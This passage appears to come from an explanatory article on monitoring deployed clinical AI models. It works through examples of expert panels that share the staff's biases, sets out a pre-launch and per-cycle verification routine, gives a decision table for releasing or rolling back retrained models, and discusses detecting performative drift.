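Suppose staff are right in only 40% of overrides, so that the true gain at a 10% override rate is −2 points. A panel that is right 90% of the time, whether the staff or the model made the error, will side with the staff in 42% of overrides. The company then estimates a gain of −1.6 points, which is too close to zero but has the right sign.

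Now suppose the panel shares the staff's beliefs. It recognises 95% of the cases in which staff are right but only 60% of those in which the model is right. It therefore sides with the staff in 62% of overrides (0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 40%), and the company estimates a gain of 2.4 points. A larger sample would make the company more confident in this wrong estimate.

Methods that estimate the truth from raters' answers alone can't correct an error that most raters share. The method in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) allows for errors that raters share because a case is difficult. But the paper recommends verified labels when a company can collect them and when the raters' errors may be related in other ways, as they might be for doctors with the same training.

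A company should therefore choose experts whose mistakes are likely to differ from those of its staff, and give them evidence the staff did not have. Testing the panel on some cases where the truth is known will show whether it favours the staff. For suspected clots, scanning a small random sample of cases may be more informative than collecting many opinions.

### A monitoring routine

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) observes that clinicians often check deployed models manually and sporadically, and that averages can hide a decline in performance for some groups of patients. Checking models on a fixed routine makes such a decline harder to miss. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues recommend planning updates before launch, when it is still possible to measure people who have never used the model.

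Before launch, the company should:

1. Measure the accuracy of unaided staff on a random sample of verified cases, separately for each important type of case and error.
2. Set aside some verified cases that will never enter the training data, and keep a copy of every model and its training set.
3. Set up records of the model version, the suggestion, the final decision and any new test for each case. For a random share of cases, staff should also record an answer before they see the suggestion.
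4. Decide who will establish the truth, whether a holdout set is acceptable, and how large a loss would stop an update. Writing these rules down early prevents people from adjusting them to fit the results.

In each cycle, the company verifies a random sample of overrides, a sample of cases where the old and new models differ, and a smaller sample of all cases. If 10% of cases are overrides, a random sample of 250 from all cases will include about 25 overrides, which also count towards the override check. When outcomes arrive late, the company should add them to the record of the model that was in use at the time. It can also calculate the loop's fixed point from three successive models to see which answers to examine before the loop reaches them.

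The company also has to check its judges. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* recommends having a judge periodically re-rate the same verified cases, because if the ratings change, the judge has changed. But old cases can't show whether the judge is reliable on today's patients, so experts should review new cases too.

These results lead to different actions:

| Finding | Action |
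|---|---|
| The new model is no worse than the old one, overall or for any important type of case | Release it |
| The human gain is negative, but the new model is no worse | Release it, and look for errors that staff and the model share |
| The new model is worse | Keep the old one and examine the latest labels |
| The model in use is worse than an earlier one on current cases | Return to the earlier model |
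| People do worse with the model than without it | Withdraw its suggestions, at least for the affected cases |
| The samples are too small to tell | Keep the current model and verify more cases |

A company may also stop retraining because there is little left to gain. If people override 1% of suggestions, copying their decisions can raise accuracy by at most one percentage point, and a company that can't tell whether accuracy rose or fell risks losing as much. Changes in the outside world are a good reason to continue, since a fixed model will become outdated.

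If accuracy falls, the company needs to know whether the outside world or the model itself has changed the data. Fybish and Susnjak describe CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, a method designed to distinguish the two. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) suggests regularly setting aside some cases to test whether predictions are changing outcomes. The company needs newer data if the outside world has changed, but if the model caused the change, it needs data that the model did not influence.

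A company that returns to an earlier model must also remove or correct the labels that caused the decline, or the next retraining will cause the decline again. Staff may have lost skill or learned to trust the model when they shouldn't, so their decisions with the earlier model may be worse than they once were. The company should therefore repeat the override check after the return instead of relying on the old results.
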